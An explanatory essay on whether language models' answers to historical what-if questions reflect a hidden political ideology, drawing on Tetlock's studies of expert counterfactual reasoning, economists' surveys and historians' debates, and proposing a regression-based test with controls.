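# Do language models' answers to historical what-if questions follow a hidden ideology?

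## What a historical what-if question asks, and what it would mean for ideology to answer it

A historical what-if question asks what would have happened if something in the past had been different. A claim that answers it is called a counterfactual. People used to ask mainly historians such questions, but now they also ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models reply in fluent paragraphs even when there is little evidence.

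Would Germany have won the First World War if the United States had stayed out? The antecedent is the supposed change, here that Congress never declares war in April 1917. The consequent is the claimed outcome, a German victory. A connecting principle is the causal rule that links the two, and people often leave it unspoken. Someone who answers "yes, because the Allies would have run out of men" is relying on a rule such as "in a long war the side with the larger reserves wins". The antecedent is also open to interpretation, because a neutral United States might have kept lending money to Britain or might have stopped, and the war would have gone quite differently in each case.

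The answer depends a good deal on episode facts, meaning evidence particular to one case, and anyone who gets them wrong will probably answer badly. In the First World War, for example, about two million American soldiers reached France before the armistice, more than 200,000 a month in the summer of 1918. By the spring of 1917 Britain had nearly run out of ways to pay for American supplies. Russia's collapse freed German divisions for the offensive of March 1918, while German civilians went hungry under the Allied blockade.

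These facts do not settle whether the French army, parts of which had mutinied in 1917, would have held on if no Americans were coming, or whether Berlin would have offered terms that London could accept. No document records decisions that nobody had to make, so people rely on a general commitment, an abstract belief that applies to many episodes, such as "deterrence works" or "markets correct themselves". Two people can accept every number in the previous paragraph and still imagine different outcomes. Someone who thinks American power generally keeps Europe stable will tend to imagine a continent under German rule, while someone who thinks great powers do most harm by joining other people's wars will tend to imagine stalemate, a compromise peace and perhaps no Hitler.

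### Every causal claim contains a what-if

The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow argued in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?* (2000) that nobody who writes about causes can avoid counterfactuals, though many historians have dismissed them as idle speculation. His later article, *Counterfactuals, History and Fiction* (2009), explains that saying x caused y assumes that, other things being equal, y would not have occurred without x. "American entry won the war for the Allies" is therefore also a claim about a war without the Americans. Even the historian E. H. Carr, who opposed counterfactuals, wrote that Stalin hijacked the Bolshevik Revolution, which implies that Soviet socialism would have developed differently without him. This rule about causes needs some care when another cause would have had a similar effect. The murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand caused the war of 1914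 even if another crisis would have set off a European war by 1916.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a given cause, and language models do not change that. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a study that uses models whose knowledge stops at a past date, considers a design in which two models share a historical base and differ only in the later information they receive. The paper accepts that there would be no historical record of the counterfactual branch to check the answers against.

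Evidence constrains some what-ifs much more than others. Lebow describes how the historian Jay Winter estimated the age structure of British losses in the First World War. Winter used prewar life-insurance data to project the death rates Britain would have had in peacetime, then compared them with the actual rates for each age group. The only connecting principle is that peacetime mortality would have continued along its earlier path, and few people have a political stake in that. It is harder to judge whether France and Britain could have deterred Hitler by standing firm in the 1930s, but historians have used German documents to look for the point at which he could no longer be deterred. Theories about whole societies are the hardest to check. Mark Elvin's account of why Chinese empires weakened rests on a general rule about the rising cost of defending a large territory. Elvin gives many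 examples, but Lebow objects that he never shows Chinese leaders adopting the policies for the reasons he gives.

The Cuban missile crisis shows how a general commitment can take the place of missing facts. President Kennedy believed that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had sent missiles to Cuba because he doubted American resolve, and that a tougher line at the Bay of Pigs or over Berlin would have prevented this. Lebow finds that no evidence supported this belief. It fitted the lesson policymakers had drawn from the 1930s, that weakness invites aggression. It became conventional wisdom and helped shape later decisions, including the intervention in Vietnam. Evidence that emerged in the Gorbachev era suggested instead that Khrushchev had sent the missiles secretly because he overestimated Kennedy's resolve and feared that the American navy would stop the ships.

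A what-if can be wrong, and evidence can sometimes show that it is. For a long time, scholars had no agreed way to judge the what-ifs that evidence couldn't settle, so *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (Tetlock and Belkin, 2020; first published in 1996) proposed criteria for telling plausible conjectures from implausible ones. Lebow observed that without such criteria, readers tend to accept an argument when they already like its underlying principle. Philip Tetlock, one of the book's editors, has measured this tendency among experts.

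### What "ideology" and "hidden" mean for a model

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's ideology by its behaviour, as a relatively stable pattern in the positions it expresses under repeated questioning. Political scientists similarly infer legislators' ideology from their recorded votes. Applied to historical what-ifs, a model's ideology is a regular pattern in its answers to unrelated questions, such as what would have happened if a war had been avoided, a law had not passed or a bailout had been refused. In everyday speech an ideology is a set of convictions, and whether a language model can have convictions is disputed, but this definition makes no claim about inner belief.

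Aldahoul and colleagues prefer "ideology" to "bias" because a bias is a departure from some correct or neutral value, and political neutrality has no settled definition. They also warn against assuming that one fixed ideology underlies the answers, since a model's positions depend heavily on the wording of the prompt and on any role it assigns. People feel some pressure to keep their opinions consistent, from their party, their reputation and their own discomfort at contradiction. Models don't have these pressures, so their positions can be more scattered. When the researchers compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters, they found that the models' overall scores looked moderate because strongly partisan positions on different topics offset one another. Similarly, a model might give hawkish answers to what-if questions about wars and pro-government answers to those about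 banks, and look centrist on average.

A pattern is hidden if the model does not state it in the answer and a reader could not detect it from one answer alone. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a reply that shows why the second condition matters. A model was asked what would have happened if American women had flown in combat in the Second World War. It predicted little effect on the outcome of the war and a large effect afterwards, with earlier progress towards equal pay, veterans' recognition and women's integration into the armed forces. It drew on facts about the episode, including the record of the Women Airforce Service Pilots, who ferried aircraft and trained male pilots but could not fly in combat.

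The postwar half of that answer also depends on a general assumption, roughly that groups who fight for a country gain fuller citizenship in it, which the model did not present as an assumption. A historian might instead assume that societies reverse wartime exceptions once the men come home, and could cite the dissolution of the same women's programme in 1944. Nobody can tell from this reply whether the model's choice was political. That would take many more answers, including some about groups and wars with different political associations.

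If a model has such a pattern, it acquired it in training, which has two main stages. Developers first train a network to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing, adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors. This produces a base model, which can continue a passage but hasn't been specifically trained to answer questions. Developers then train it further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers. The result is an instruction-tuned model, the kind most people use. A leaning could come from the mix of opinions in the text, or from the preferences of the people who wrote and rated the answers.

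### Theory, leaning and the commonest view

Suppose a model answers that more Americans would have found work if Congress had not introduced a federal minimum wage in 1938. That answer sounds pro-market. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses the minimum wage to illustrate how two coherent frameworks lead to opposite predictions. A market-oriented framework predicts less hiring because labour costs more. An intervention-oriented framework, which favours government action to correct market failures, predicts that employment will not fall, because demand will be stronger or workers will be better matched to jobs.

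The model may be using a sound general theory, which is not in itself a bias. Answering a what-if requires some principle that connects causes to effects, and a well-tested principle is better than a hunch. But a theory's predictions depend on conditions. In standard economics, a minimum wage can reduce employment where many employers compete for workers, but raise it where a single mill dominates the town and holds wages down. A model applying the theory should change its answer when the question moves from one kind of labor market to the other. It should also reach the theory's conclusions even when the theory's usual political supporters would dislike them.

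With a political leaning, by contrast, the principle changes from question to question while the favoured side stays the same. If a model applied the contested theory that threats deter aggression to American threats during the Cold War but not to Soviet ones, some fact about the two governments would have to justify the difference. If no such fact appeared, and the model's answers about trade unions and tax cuts tilted the same way, a political leaning would become the better explanation.

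A model trained to predict text may also simply repeat the view of an episode that appears most often in its training text. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) treats this as an opportunity, since simulations with language models give researchers access to the knowledge, reasoning styles and implied preferences in the training data. It is more of a problem for someone who wants to know what would actually have happened. Lebow reports that historians long thought Europe in 1914 was so primed for war that something else would have set it off had the archduke lived. A model that repeats this consensus also repeats its hindsight bias, because people raise their estimate of an event's probability once it has happened. Lebow suspects that scholars in a Europe without the war would have found the peace just as inevitable and credited it to trade, international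 law and the labour movement. All the history in a model's training text comes from the world where the war took place, which could push its answers towards "it would have happened anyway". That bias is not obviously left-wing or right-wing.

These explanations overlap. If the most common view leans the same way across many unrelated episodes, a model that merely repeats it has an ideology under the behavioural definition. Users get the same slanted answers whatever the cause, but a developer trying to correct the slant would want to know where it comes from. One-sided answers don't prove that a model leans one way, because if the evidence on a group of questions mostly favours one side, accurate answers will too.

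### How direct the evidence is

A direct test would ask language models a politically balanced set of historical what-if questions, measure the models' general commitments separately, and check whether those commitments predict the answers after accounting for the facts of each episode. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this, but existing research addresses the question indirectly in several ways.

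Wang and colleagues' study is the closest in subject. They put 220 open-ended what-ifs to six leading models. Of these questions, 79 belong to the humanities and social sciences, where the largest groups are about states, regimes and wars. They scored answers on whether each causal step holds together and whether the answer covers the important mechanisms, but deliberately did not require a particular conclusion, so two answers with opposite politics could earn the same mark. They also chose the questions for clarity and causal depth and did not try to balance them politically.

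Yanjie He's *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) is closer in form. It names a real policy, a country and a year, and asks whether some outcome would have risen, fallen or stayed much the same without the policy. It studies how a model's reasoning is affected by how intuitive a case is, so it is more a source of rival explanations than a test of ideology.

Other researchers have used models to act out altered versions of history. In *War and Peace (WarAgent)* (2023), model-driven agents play the countries of the First World War, and the experimenters replace the event that triggered it with invented ones of varying intensity. *WarAgent* used models that are now long out of date, but it notes that an agent may be recalling the real war when it seems to be reasoning about an altered one, and that problem remains. *From Script to Stage* (2025) replays the Cuban missile crisis with a Kennedy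 who always takes a hard line. The simulation ended in local fighting but no full-scale war.

That ending is hard to interpret. Lebow describes colleagues who were sure that superior American force left Moscow no choice but to back down. But he points out that, unknown to the Kennedy administration, Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear missiles and permission to use them against an invasion. An answerer could conclude that a harder American line leads to surrender, a local clash or a nuclear exchange, depending on which facts and principle they apply. The simulated outcome does not show which facts and principle the model relied on.

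Most of the evidence about politics itself comes from questions about real events. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) gives models two conflicting national accounts of the same historical event and asks them to evaluate both. A preference for one country's account might well carry over to guesses about wars that never happened, but the experiment does not test this.

Lee and colleagues ask models for the direction of economic effects that published studies have already estimated, so they can count errors and see which way the errors lean. Each estimate is itself a counterfactual claim about what employment or prices would have been without some policy or event. But economists can often estimate this from a comparison group, such as similar firms or regions that the change did not reach. The First World War has no comparison group, so answers about what would have happened without it can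 depend more on general commitments. That is a reason to expect a leaning to matter more in historical what-ifs than in economics, but no one has yet measured whether it does.

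## Studies of human experts: how far general beliefs predict their what-ifs

Psychologists measured how strongly general beliefs influence answers to historical what-ifs long before language models could answer them. Most of this work comes from Philip Tetlock, who surveyed professional observers of world politics. His chapter *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (2002) contrasts two ways of reasoning. Reasoning is theory-driven if an expert's abstract preconceptions predict their answers, and data-driven if the particular facts of each episode constrain those answers. Tetlock found that experts generally tended towards theory-driven reasoning, especially those who strongly preferred simple explanations and settled questions.

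### Ninety-four specialists and the near misses of history

The main evidence is in Tetlock's *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998). A close-call counterfactual is a claim that a small change would have led to a very different historical outcome. Such claims are awkward for anyone with a general theory of why events turned out as they did. If Germany nearly won the First World War, it is harder to argue that the balance of power made its defeat inevitable.

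In his first study, Tetlock questioned 94 specialists. One set of questions measured their general beliefs about world politics, including how strongly they believed in balancing, the idea that countries will combine to stop any country that threatens to dominate, and how well they thought nuclear deterrence works. Another set measured a cognitive style, the preference for closure and simplicity. People who score high on it dislike ambiguity and want an explanation that settles the matter. The specialists then judged close-call counterfactuals about the two world wars and the Cold War.

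Tetlock distinguished three ways to resist a close-call counterfactual. Suppose someone suggests that Germany would have dominated Europe if it had not resumed unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917, because the United States would have stayed out of the war. A believer in the balance of power can deny the antecedent, arguing that the German navy and high command were bound to get their submarine campaign sooner or later. They can deny the connecting principle, arguing that an exhausted German army could not have won even if the United States had stayed neutral. Or they can grant both and invoke a second-order counterfactual, a claim that other forces would have brought history back to its course. For example, they can argue that a victorious Germany would soon have faced a new coalition and lost its dominance.

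Some of these replies are easier to check against evidence than others. German records can show how close the government came to rejecting the submarine campaign. Estimates of reserves, food and shipping can at least narrow the argument about American neutrality. But there are no records of the new coalition, because it is hypothetical, so anyone who invokes it has to rely almost entirely on the general belief that the close call was supposed to test.

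Tetlock used regressions to see how well beliefs and cognitive style predicted resistance. In simplified form, each had this structure:

resistance = a + b × belief + c × style + d × (belief × style) + error

The coefficient b measures how much resistance rises with the general belief, and c measures how much it rises with the taste for closure. The coefficient d measures their interaction, which is how much the effect of the belief depends on the person's taste for closure. Together, these explained 34 to 48 percent of the variance in how specialists treated the close calls, depending on the regression.

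That is a strong relationship for survey research, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.6 to 0.7 between predicted and actual resistance. The sample was only 94 people, but with three predictors, the standard correction for small samples would lower the percentages by only about two points. The percentages also reflect cognitive style, so they overstate what the beliefs alone could predict. More than half the variance remained unexplained. Some of it was presumably random error, and some may have come from what the specialists knew about each episode.

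Tetlock also merged the beliefs into a single scale, which he called "anticommunist realpolitik". Together with cognitive style, it explained 49 percent of the variance. This result bears most directly on ideology as a pattern across unrelated questions, because the single scale predicted at least as well as the specific ones. It should have predicted less well if each what-if had depended only on a narrow theory about its own subject. Longer scales contain less random error, which may partly explain the result, but the specialists' views on Europe's wars and on the Cold War were evidently part of a common outlook.

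### "I was almost right"

The second study in the 1998 paper examined failed predictions. Experts had made conditional forecasts, predicting that an event would follow if certain conditions held. When the event did not happen, many defended their forecast by saying that the event had nearly happened. For example, after the Soviet coup of August 1991 failed, someone who had predicted that hardliners would keep the Soviet Union together could say that the plotters came within a few decisions of success, and that the theory behind the forecast was therefore sound.

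Experts who strongly preferred closure and simplicity were especially likely to use this defence. In the first study, the same kind of expert was especially likely to reject close calls. They accepted that history could easily have gone differently when this would save their theory, but not when it would undermine it.

"I was almost right" can be true. The coup might have succeeded with more resolute leaders, and its failure alone does not make a 60 percent forecast a blunder. Using the argument unevenly would show bias. A forecaster who applied it fairly would also say, after a prediction came true, that events had nearly gone the other way.

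### Liberals, conservatives and imaginary archives

Tetlock examined political outlook more directly in a 1999 article, also called *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, which compared experts' ideological views with their beliefs about alternative histories. The experts disagreed sharply about the Soviet Union. Liberals were more willing to believe that the country could have taken a gentler course under different leaders, while conservatives saw a more rigid system and gave American pressure more credit for the eventual Soviet retreat.

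Such a correlation could arise because experts' political views shape their what-ifs, or because years of studying the Soviet Union shape their political views. Tetlock therefore also ran experiments in which he asked experts to imagine that researchers had found new documents in the archives, and varied whether the discovery supported or undermined a particular what-if. The experts tended to find reasons to discount discoveries that went against their views, and so kept much of their confidence.

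Some of this caution is reasonable. A person with good grounds for a belief should examine a surprising document more carefully than one that agrees with other evidence. But if two memoranda come from the same archive and were found in the same way, an expert who considers forgery a serious possibility for one should consider it a serious possibility for the other. Experts who apply different standards can read the same new evidence and still disagree as much as before.

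### When a belief obliges its holder to reject a what-if

Tetlock himself raised the objection that some of the links he found may be logical rather than psychological. Anyone who believes that every attempt to dominate Europe provokes a coalition strong enough to defeat it must, to be consistent, reject a what-if in which Germany dominates Europe for good. Similarly, an engineer would reject a claim that a perpetual-motion machine nearly worked, and people would not call that ideological. On this reading, the regressions show only that specialists understand what their theories imply.

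His reply relies on the interaction between belief and cognitive style. The belief predicted resistance to close calls more strongly among experts who preferred closure and simplicity. If consistency were the whole explanation, the belief should predict resistance about equally well in people of every cognitive style, because everyone who holds a belief is equally committed to what it implies.

This reply weakens the objection but does not remove it. People who like closure may hold the belief in a stricter form. Someone who thinks coalitions always stop a country seeking dominance cannot accept a lasting German victory, but someone who thinks they usually do can see it as an unlikely exception. A questionnaire that records only how strongly people agree could give both the same score, even though their different answers follow logically from different beliefs.

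The failed forecasts make a purely logical account harder to defend, because no theory of the balance of power or of Soviet politics requires someone who holds it to think that a failed prediction nearly came true. The imaginary archives are also hard to explain that way, since the experts were judging the quality of evidence and not just working out what a theory implies.

Tetlock's reply is hard to apply to language models because it depends on a personality measure designed for people. A test of models would have to vary the question instead.

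### What happens when experts imagine the alternatives in detail

Tetlock and Lebow continued this work in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001). A covering law is a general rule under which certain conditions are supposed to lead to a certain event. Their correlational studies again found that experts who preferred closure and simplicity were more likely to reject close calls that threatened such laws. Their experiments tested whether changing the task could make experts rely less on these laws.

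In one experiment, experts judged how likely peaceful and more violent endings to the Cuban missile crisis had been at successive points in the crisis. The researchers also broke the violent endings into more specific possibilities, such as fighting that stayed in the Caribbean and fighting that spread beyond it. Thinking through these possibilities made the peaceful ending seem less inevitable to the experts, and their general beliefs predicted their answers less well.

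Tetlock and Lebow found that the detail also inflated experts' probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that an expert gives a peaceful ending an 80 percent chance and a violent one 20 percent. The expert then considers five separate kinds of violent ending and gives each 8 percent. The violent endings now add up to 40 percent. With the peaceful ending still at 80, the total is 120 percent, which is impossible for outcomes that exclude one another. Each scenario seems plausible once it is described, and people do not lower the others enough to compensate.

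So prompting experts to use their imagination could correct one bias while introducing another. Experts who started from a general law of history risked treating what happened as inevitable, while those who worked through many scenarios risked believing in too many of them. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported that the more flexible thinkers, who were better forecasters, were also more prone to believing in too many scenarios. A long and specific what-if may therefore seem less ideological than a short one without being more accurate.

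### Whether theory-driven answers are less accurate

None of these studies could check whether an expert's what-if answer was right. The closest check is for a related task, which Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025) call retrodiction. In *Predicting the Past*, they propose that historians predict what unseen documents will show, then check the predictions when archives open. They distinguish this from counterfactual reasoning because retrodiction concerns what did happen.

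Gill and colleagues give the example of Britain's unpaid First World War debt to the United States. At least one historian had concluded that the debt in effect stopped being an issue in 1940, as Churchill and Roosevelt grew close. No direct evidence supported this, so it amounted to a prediction about what the missing records would show. Documents from both sides of the Atlantic later showed that the debt continued to cause diplomatic tension for decades. A general belief that warm relations between leaders end old quarrels could easily have led to the historian's conclusion, though Gill and colleagues do not say that it did.

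The paper, which Tetlock co-wrote, suggests running tournaments. Organisers would choose recently released documents, give historians the background, and record their predictions, reasons and confidence. Historians with rival interpretations could agree beforehand which finding would count against whom. The tournaments could show whose general beliefs tend to fill gaps correctly, though they would not settle what would have happened without a war.

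Forecasting tournaments in the 1980s and 1990s collected nearly 30,000 predictions from experts. Researchers divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who explain events through one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on several ideas depending on the case. The hedgehogs did no better than random guessing, while the foxes did modestly better. Thinking style predicted accuracy better than political beliefs did. An expert's politics may therefore be a good guide to the content of their what-ifs but a poor guide to their general reliability.

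Nobody yet knows whether foxes are also better at predicting the past. A sweeping theory is attractive there because it can fill many gaps consistently. Gill and colleagues mention the historian Eric Hobsbawm, who thought his Marxism helped him understand the past, while critics thought it clouded his judgement. They suggest finding the claims in his books that went beyond the evidence available at the time and checking them against evidence that has emerged since.

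The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *Tetlock and Counter-factual History* (2015) that research like Tetlock's makes experts look worse than they are. He points out that Tetlock deliberately left out questions experts would find too easy, so the forecasting results show overconfidence on controversial topics, not on everything. Caplan thinks many what-ifs are fairly easy if they remove a rare and powerful event and look only a decade or two ahead. For example, if Julius Caesar had not been assassinated, he would very likely have ruled for another five to ten years, and the civil war that followed his death would not have occurred.

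This is a fair warning, because Tetlock's close calls were politically and theoretically loaded. The 34 to 48 percent should not be taken as the influence of general beliefs on every kind of what-if. But Caplan's own examples suggest that people may disagree about which questions are easy. He considers it very likely that Europe would have stayed at peace for at least a few more years if the archduke had lived, because incidents shocking enough to start a major war are rare. The historians Lebow described, who thought war was coming anyway, reasoned instead from the tensions of 1914, and the choice between these two starting points is itself a general commitment.

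### Economists' values and their estimates

Economists are a useful comparison because they often have data on the questions that divide them. *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies* (Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba, 1998) reports a 1996 survey of specialists at 40 leading American research universities. The respondents were 65 labour economists and 69 public economists, who study taxes and government spending. They gave their opinions on policies, estimated the size of economic effects, and answered four questions about their values, such as whether they favoured more redistribution of income and how they weighed efficiency against equality.

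The economists' values were closely related to their policy opinions, with a median correlation of 0.53 among the labour economists and 0.35 among the public economists. Their values were much more weakly related to their estimates of how the economy works, with medians of 0.18 and 0.15. This weaker link was still probably not due to chance. If the answers were unrelated, a typical correlation in samples of this size would be less than 0.1, and about 5 percent of the correlations would be statistically significant. In fact, 30 percent were significant for the labour economists and 18 percent for the public economists, though these were not independent tests because the four values questions overlapped so much.

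The medians also mix politically charged estimates with technical ones, such as the price of a private annuity. The regressions that Fuchs and colleagues published for individual questions imply a correlation of about 0.34 between left-leaning values and attributing more of the pay gap between men and women to employer discrimination. The correlation between left-leaning values and the belief that state funding of schools would raise test scores is similar. The correlation is only about 0.2 for the minimum wage, where economists on the left expect slightly smaller job losses among teenagers.

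Values alone accounted for about 51 percent of the variation in economists' opinions about whether to raise the minimum wage, and adding each economist's estimate of the job losses did not improve the prediction at all. Two economists could agree on how many jobs would be lost and still disagree about the policy, because they cared differently about who would gain. Anyone looking for ideology in an answer about the minimum wage therefore has to separate the predicted effect from the recommendation.

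A few of the questions were true what-ifs. One asked what Americans' personal saving rate, then about 5 percent of disposable income, would have been without Social Security, the public pension system. The median answer was 8 percent, and the middle half ran from 6 to 10. A theory associated with the economist Robert Barro predicts little difference, because households would adjust their saving to offset what the government does. Most respondents implicitly rejected this theory. Those who thought people would have saved more without Social Security were also more supportive of compulsory private retirement accounts.

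Economists also estimated how much larger the economy would eventually have become under the 1986 tax reform, had Congress left it as passed, than under the earlier tax system. The median was 1 percent, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.2 to 3 percent, and 30 percent of respondents gave no estimate. For the effect of a 1993 tax law, 51 percent gave none. Only 6 percent declined to estimate how much unions raise wages, a subject with a large research literature, and the middle half of those estimates lay between 10 and 15 percent. The economists agreed more, and more of them gave estimates, when they had more evidence.

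The economists who did answer were often overconfident. Fuchs and colleagues asked each economist for a range they were 95 percent confident contained the true figure. For most questions, a large share of these ranges did not include the average of their fellow economists' best estimates.

The median of 0.18 is not directly comparable with Tetlock's results, so it doesn't show that economists are much less ideological than specialists in world politics. Tetlock used scales built from several questions and chose what-ifs that would challenge particular beliefs. Fuchs and colleagues correlated single answers, and they acknowledge that respondents may have understood some questions differently, which would weaken any relationship. The direction of influence is also uncertain in both cases. For example, a person who learns that redistribution does great damage to growth may come to value redistribution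 less.

Later research found political patterns in economists' published work as well as in their survey answers. In *Political Language in Economics*, Zubin Jelveh, Bruce Kogut and Suresh Naidu trained a program to infer economists' politics from the phrases in their academic articles, using known political behaviour such as campaign donations. The inferred leanings correlated with the estimates those economists published. The most left-wing economists' estimates of how top incomes respond to taxation implied a best top tax rate of 84 percent, compared with 58 percent for the most right-wing.

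George Borjas and Nate Breznau examined how researchers' general beliefs can affect their findings in *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration* (2024). They used a project in which 71 teams of researchers received the same data and were asked whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. The researchers had stated their views on immigration policy before they began. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find more positive effects on support, and teams that opposed it tended to find more negative ones, because they chose to analyse the data differently. Good data limit how much general beliefs can affect a result, but analysts still have to decide what to compare, and their beliefs can influence those decisions even if they report every number accurately.

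### The historians' quarrel over wishful thinking

Historians have argued for decades about whether what-if history merely expresses political views. In *What Is History?* (1961), E. H. Carr observed that people like to imagine how Russia could have avoided the Bolshevik Revolution but don't do the same for the Norman Conquest. He thought this was because the people who lost out in the revolution, and their sympathisers, were still alive and still minded the outcome. Carr concluded that such speculation expressed regret and was of little use for understanding causes.

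Niall Ferguson defended counterfactual history in *Virtual History* (1997). He proposed considering only alternatives that people at the time had considered themselves, and for which documents survive. In a Hoover Institution discussion he also appealed to the law, where courts routinely ask whether a harm would have happened without a particular act, and he complained that professional historians are prejudiced against the method. Ferguson's rule is useful, but it mostly limits which alternatives to consider. Cabinet papers can show that British ministers seriously considered staying out of war in August 1914, but not how a victorious Germany would have treated its neighbours in the 1920s.

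Ferguson's own scenario for 1914 was a main target of Richard Evans's *Altered Pasts* (2014). Ferguson had suggested that if Britain had stayed neutral, a German victory might have produced something like an early European Union and spared the world the Bolshevik Revolution. Evans thought much recent what-if history was wishful thinking of this sort, and that conservative historians wrote a good deal of it. He linked the British fondness for such stories partly to regret over the loss of empire and hostility to European integration.

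Gavriel Rosenfeld argued in *Why Do We Ask "What If?"* (2002) that alternate histories always reflect present concerns but can serve either political side. A story in which things turn out worse, such as a Nazi victory, tends to vindicate the present, so it usually has a conservative effect. A story in which things turn out better expresses dissatisfaction with the present and more often suits people who want change.

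Scholars also disagree about counterfactuals for reasons that have little to do with left and right. H-Diplo/ISSF (2017), a forum for historians and political scientists, noted that scholars' approaches to counterfactuals depend on their broader beliefs about what knowledge is and how people create it. A historian who studies individual decisions will find more turning points than one who studies grain prices over two centuries, even if they vote the same way.

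Evans and Rosenfeld interpret books and essays, and neither measured how often political views predict a what-if across a representative sample. But they draw attention to how historians choose their own what-if questions, which Tetlock's surveys could not capture because he gave every specialist the same ones. A writer who asks what would have happened if Britain had stayed out of the war has already chosen to undo British intervention rather than German mobilisation or Austrian policy towards Serbia.

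## How to test a model: separating general commitments from the facts of the episode

The choice of questions matters as much in a test of language models. A set of questions that mostly imagine left-wing policies undone, or that are mostly about American wars, could bias the results. Like Tetlock's regressions, the test checks whether general commitments predict answers to what-if questions, but it also accounts for the facts of each episode. Nobody seems to have run the whole test on models yet, though researchers have tried most of its parts separately.

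### Measuring commitments and choosing what-ifs

The researcher first asks the model how far it agrees with statements that name no country, person or date, such as "states usually back down when they face superior force". Each commitment needs several statements, half of them worded the opposite way, because some models agree with almost anything. Each statement should go into a fresh conversation. Otherwise, a model that has just endorsed deterrence may endorse it again only because its earlier answer is still in the conversation.

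The next step is to write the what-if questions. Tetlock gave a good example in a 2019 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*. Conservatives think it almost self-evident that the Cold War would have continued without Ronald Reagan. Liberals think the Soviet economy was collapsing anyway, so the Cold War would have ended much as it did even if Jimmy Carter had been re-elected. A researcher can turn this disagreement into a question with two answers: if Carter had won in 1980, would the Cold War have ended by about 1991 or lasted well beyond it? Coders then mark "well beyond" as right-coded, meaning the right would prefer that answer, and "by about 1991" as left-coded. The coders should have mixed politics and finish before anyone sees the models' answers.

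The test needs a few hundred such questions from many unrelated episodes. In about half of them, the imagined change should undo something the left is proud of, and in the other half, something the right is proud of.

The facts of each episode are the hardest part to measure. A panel of historians could rate how strongly the evidence particular to each episode supports the right-coded answer. But historians have general commitments too, and if the panel leans left, a model that follows the evidence will look right-wing. Researchers can reduce this bias by recruiting historians who disagree with one another and asking them about narrow matters, such as how fast the Soviet economy was growing in 1980. They should also test the model on the same facts, since a model that is wrong about Soviet military spending may give a bad answer for no political reason.

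### The regression, with a worked example

The test can use a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of one of two answers:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × C + c × L + d × F + u + v

- p is the probability that a respondent gives the right-coded answer to a question. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which is zero when p is 50 percent.
- a is the baseline, the shared tendency towards right-coded answers when everything else is zero.
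- C is the respondent's agreement with the specific principle behind the right-coded answer, from −1 to +1. For the Carter question, this is the belief that pressure makes rivals retreat.
- L is the respondent's general lean, from −1 (left) to +1 (right), measured only on other subjects. For a question about the Cold War, it could come from statements about taxes and trade unions.
- F is how strongly the episode facts favour the right-coded answer, from −1 to +1.
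- b, c and d are the weights of C, L and F, which the researcher estimates from the answers.
- u is whatever else makes this respondent give more or fewer right-coded answers, and v is whatever else makes this question attract them. Both average zero.

Separating C from L helps address the objection that some beliefs logically oblige people to reject certain what-ifs. Someone who thinks pressure works should, to be consistent, expect a longer Cold War without Reagan, and b would measure this effect. But views on trade unions imply nothing about Soviet foreign policy, so if L still predicts the answer, a political leaning is the more likely explanation.

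The researcher estimates the weights using most of the episodes, then predicts the answers for the rest. All questions about an episode should stay in the same group, because two questions about the same war share many of the same facts. The researcher compares three versions of the regression, one with only the commitments (C and L), one with only the facts (F), and one with both. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual answer, which counts as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50 percent gives a score of 0.25.

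All the numbers in this example are invented. Model A leans right (L = +1) and model B leans left (L = −1). The weight on lean is 1, the weight on facts is 2, and the other terms are zero. Each pair of percentages gives the predicted chance of a right-coded answer, first for model A and then for model B.

| Held-out question | F | Actual answers (A, B) | Lean only | Facts only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
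| 1 | +1 | right, right | 73%, 27% | 88%, 88% | 95%, 73% |
| 2 | −1 | left, left | 73%, 27% | 12%, 12% | 27%, 5% |
| 3 | 0 | right, left | 73%, 27% | 50%, 50% | 73%, 27% |
| 4 | 0 | right, left | 73%, 27% | 50%, 50% | 73%, 27% |
| Brier score | | | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

The facts predict the answers better than the lean does, but the two together predict them best, so the lean adds information that the facts don't contain. The lean matters most on questions 3 and 4, where the facts favour neither side and the predicted chance is 73 percent for one model and 27 percent for the other. On question 1, the facts strongly favour one side and the gap is smaller, at 95 percent against 73 percent. If adding the lean had not improved the predictions, the test would have found no sign of ideology. A real test would need far more than eight answers.

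The regression compares respondents, so it cannot estimate c if they all lean the same way by about the same amount. This is a practical concern because Aldahoul and colleagues found that every model they compared with American voters fell on the Democratic side of the scale. A shared leaning would appear only in the baseline, a, which is informative only if the questions are balanced and the fact scores are fair. It is safer to add controls that compare a model with itself.

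### Four controls

Mirrored questions swap the actors' politics and keep everything else the same. For example, a researcher might describe an invented country whose left-wing government lets a large bank fail, after which a recession follows. The researcher asks the model whether a rescue would have prevented the recession, then repeats the question with a right-wing government. A model that applies a general theory of banking should give the same answer both times, so this control distinguishes a general theory from a political leaning. Real episodes rarely allow such a swap. Exchanging the American and Soviet roles in a missile crisis, for instance, would also change the geography and the weapons.

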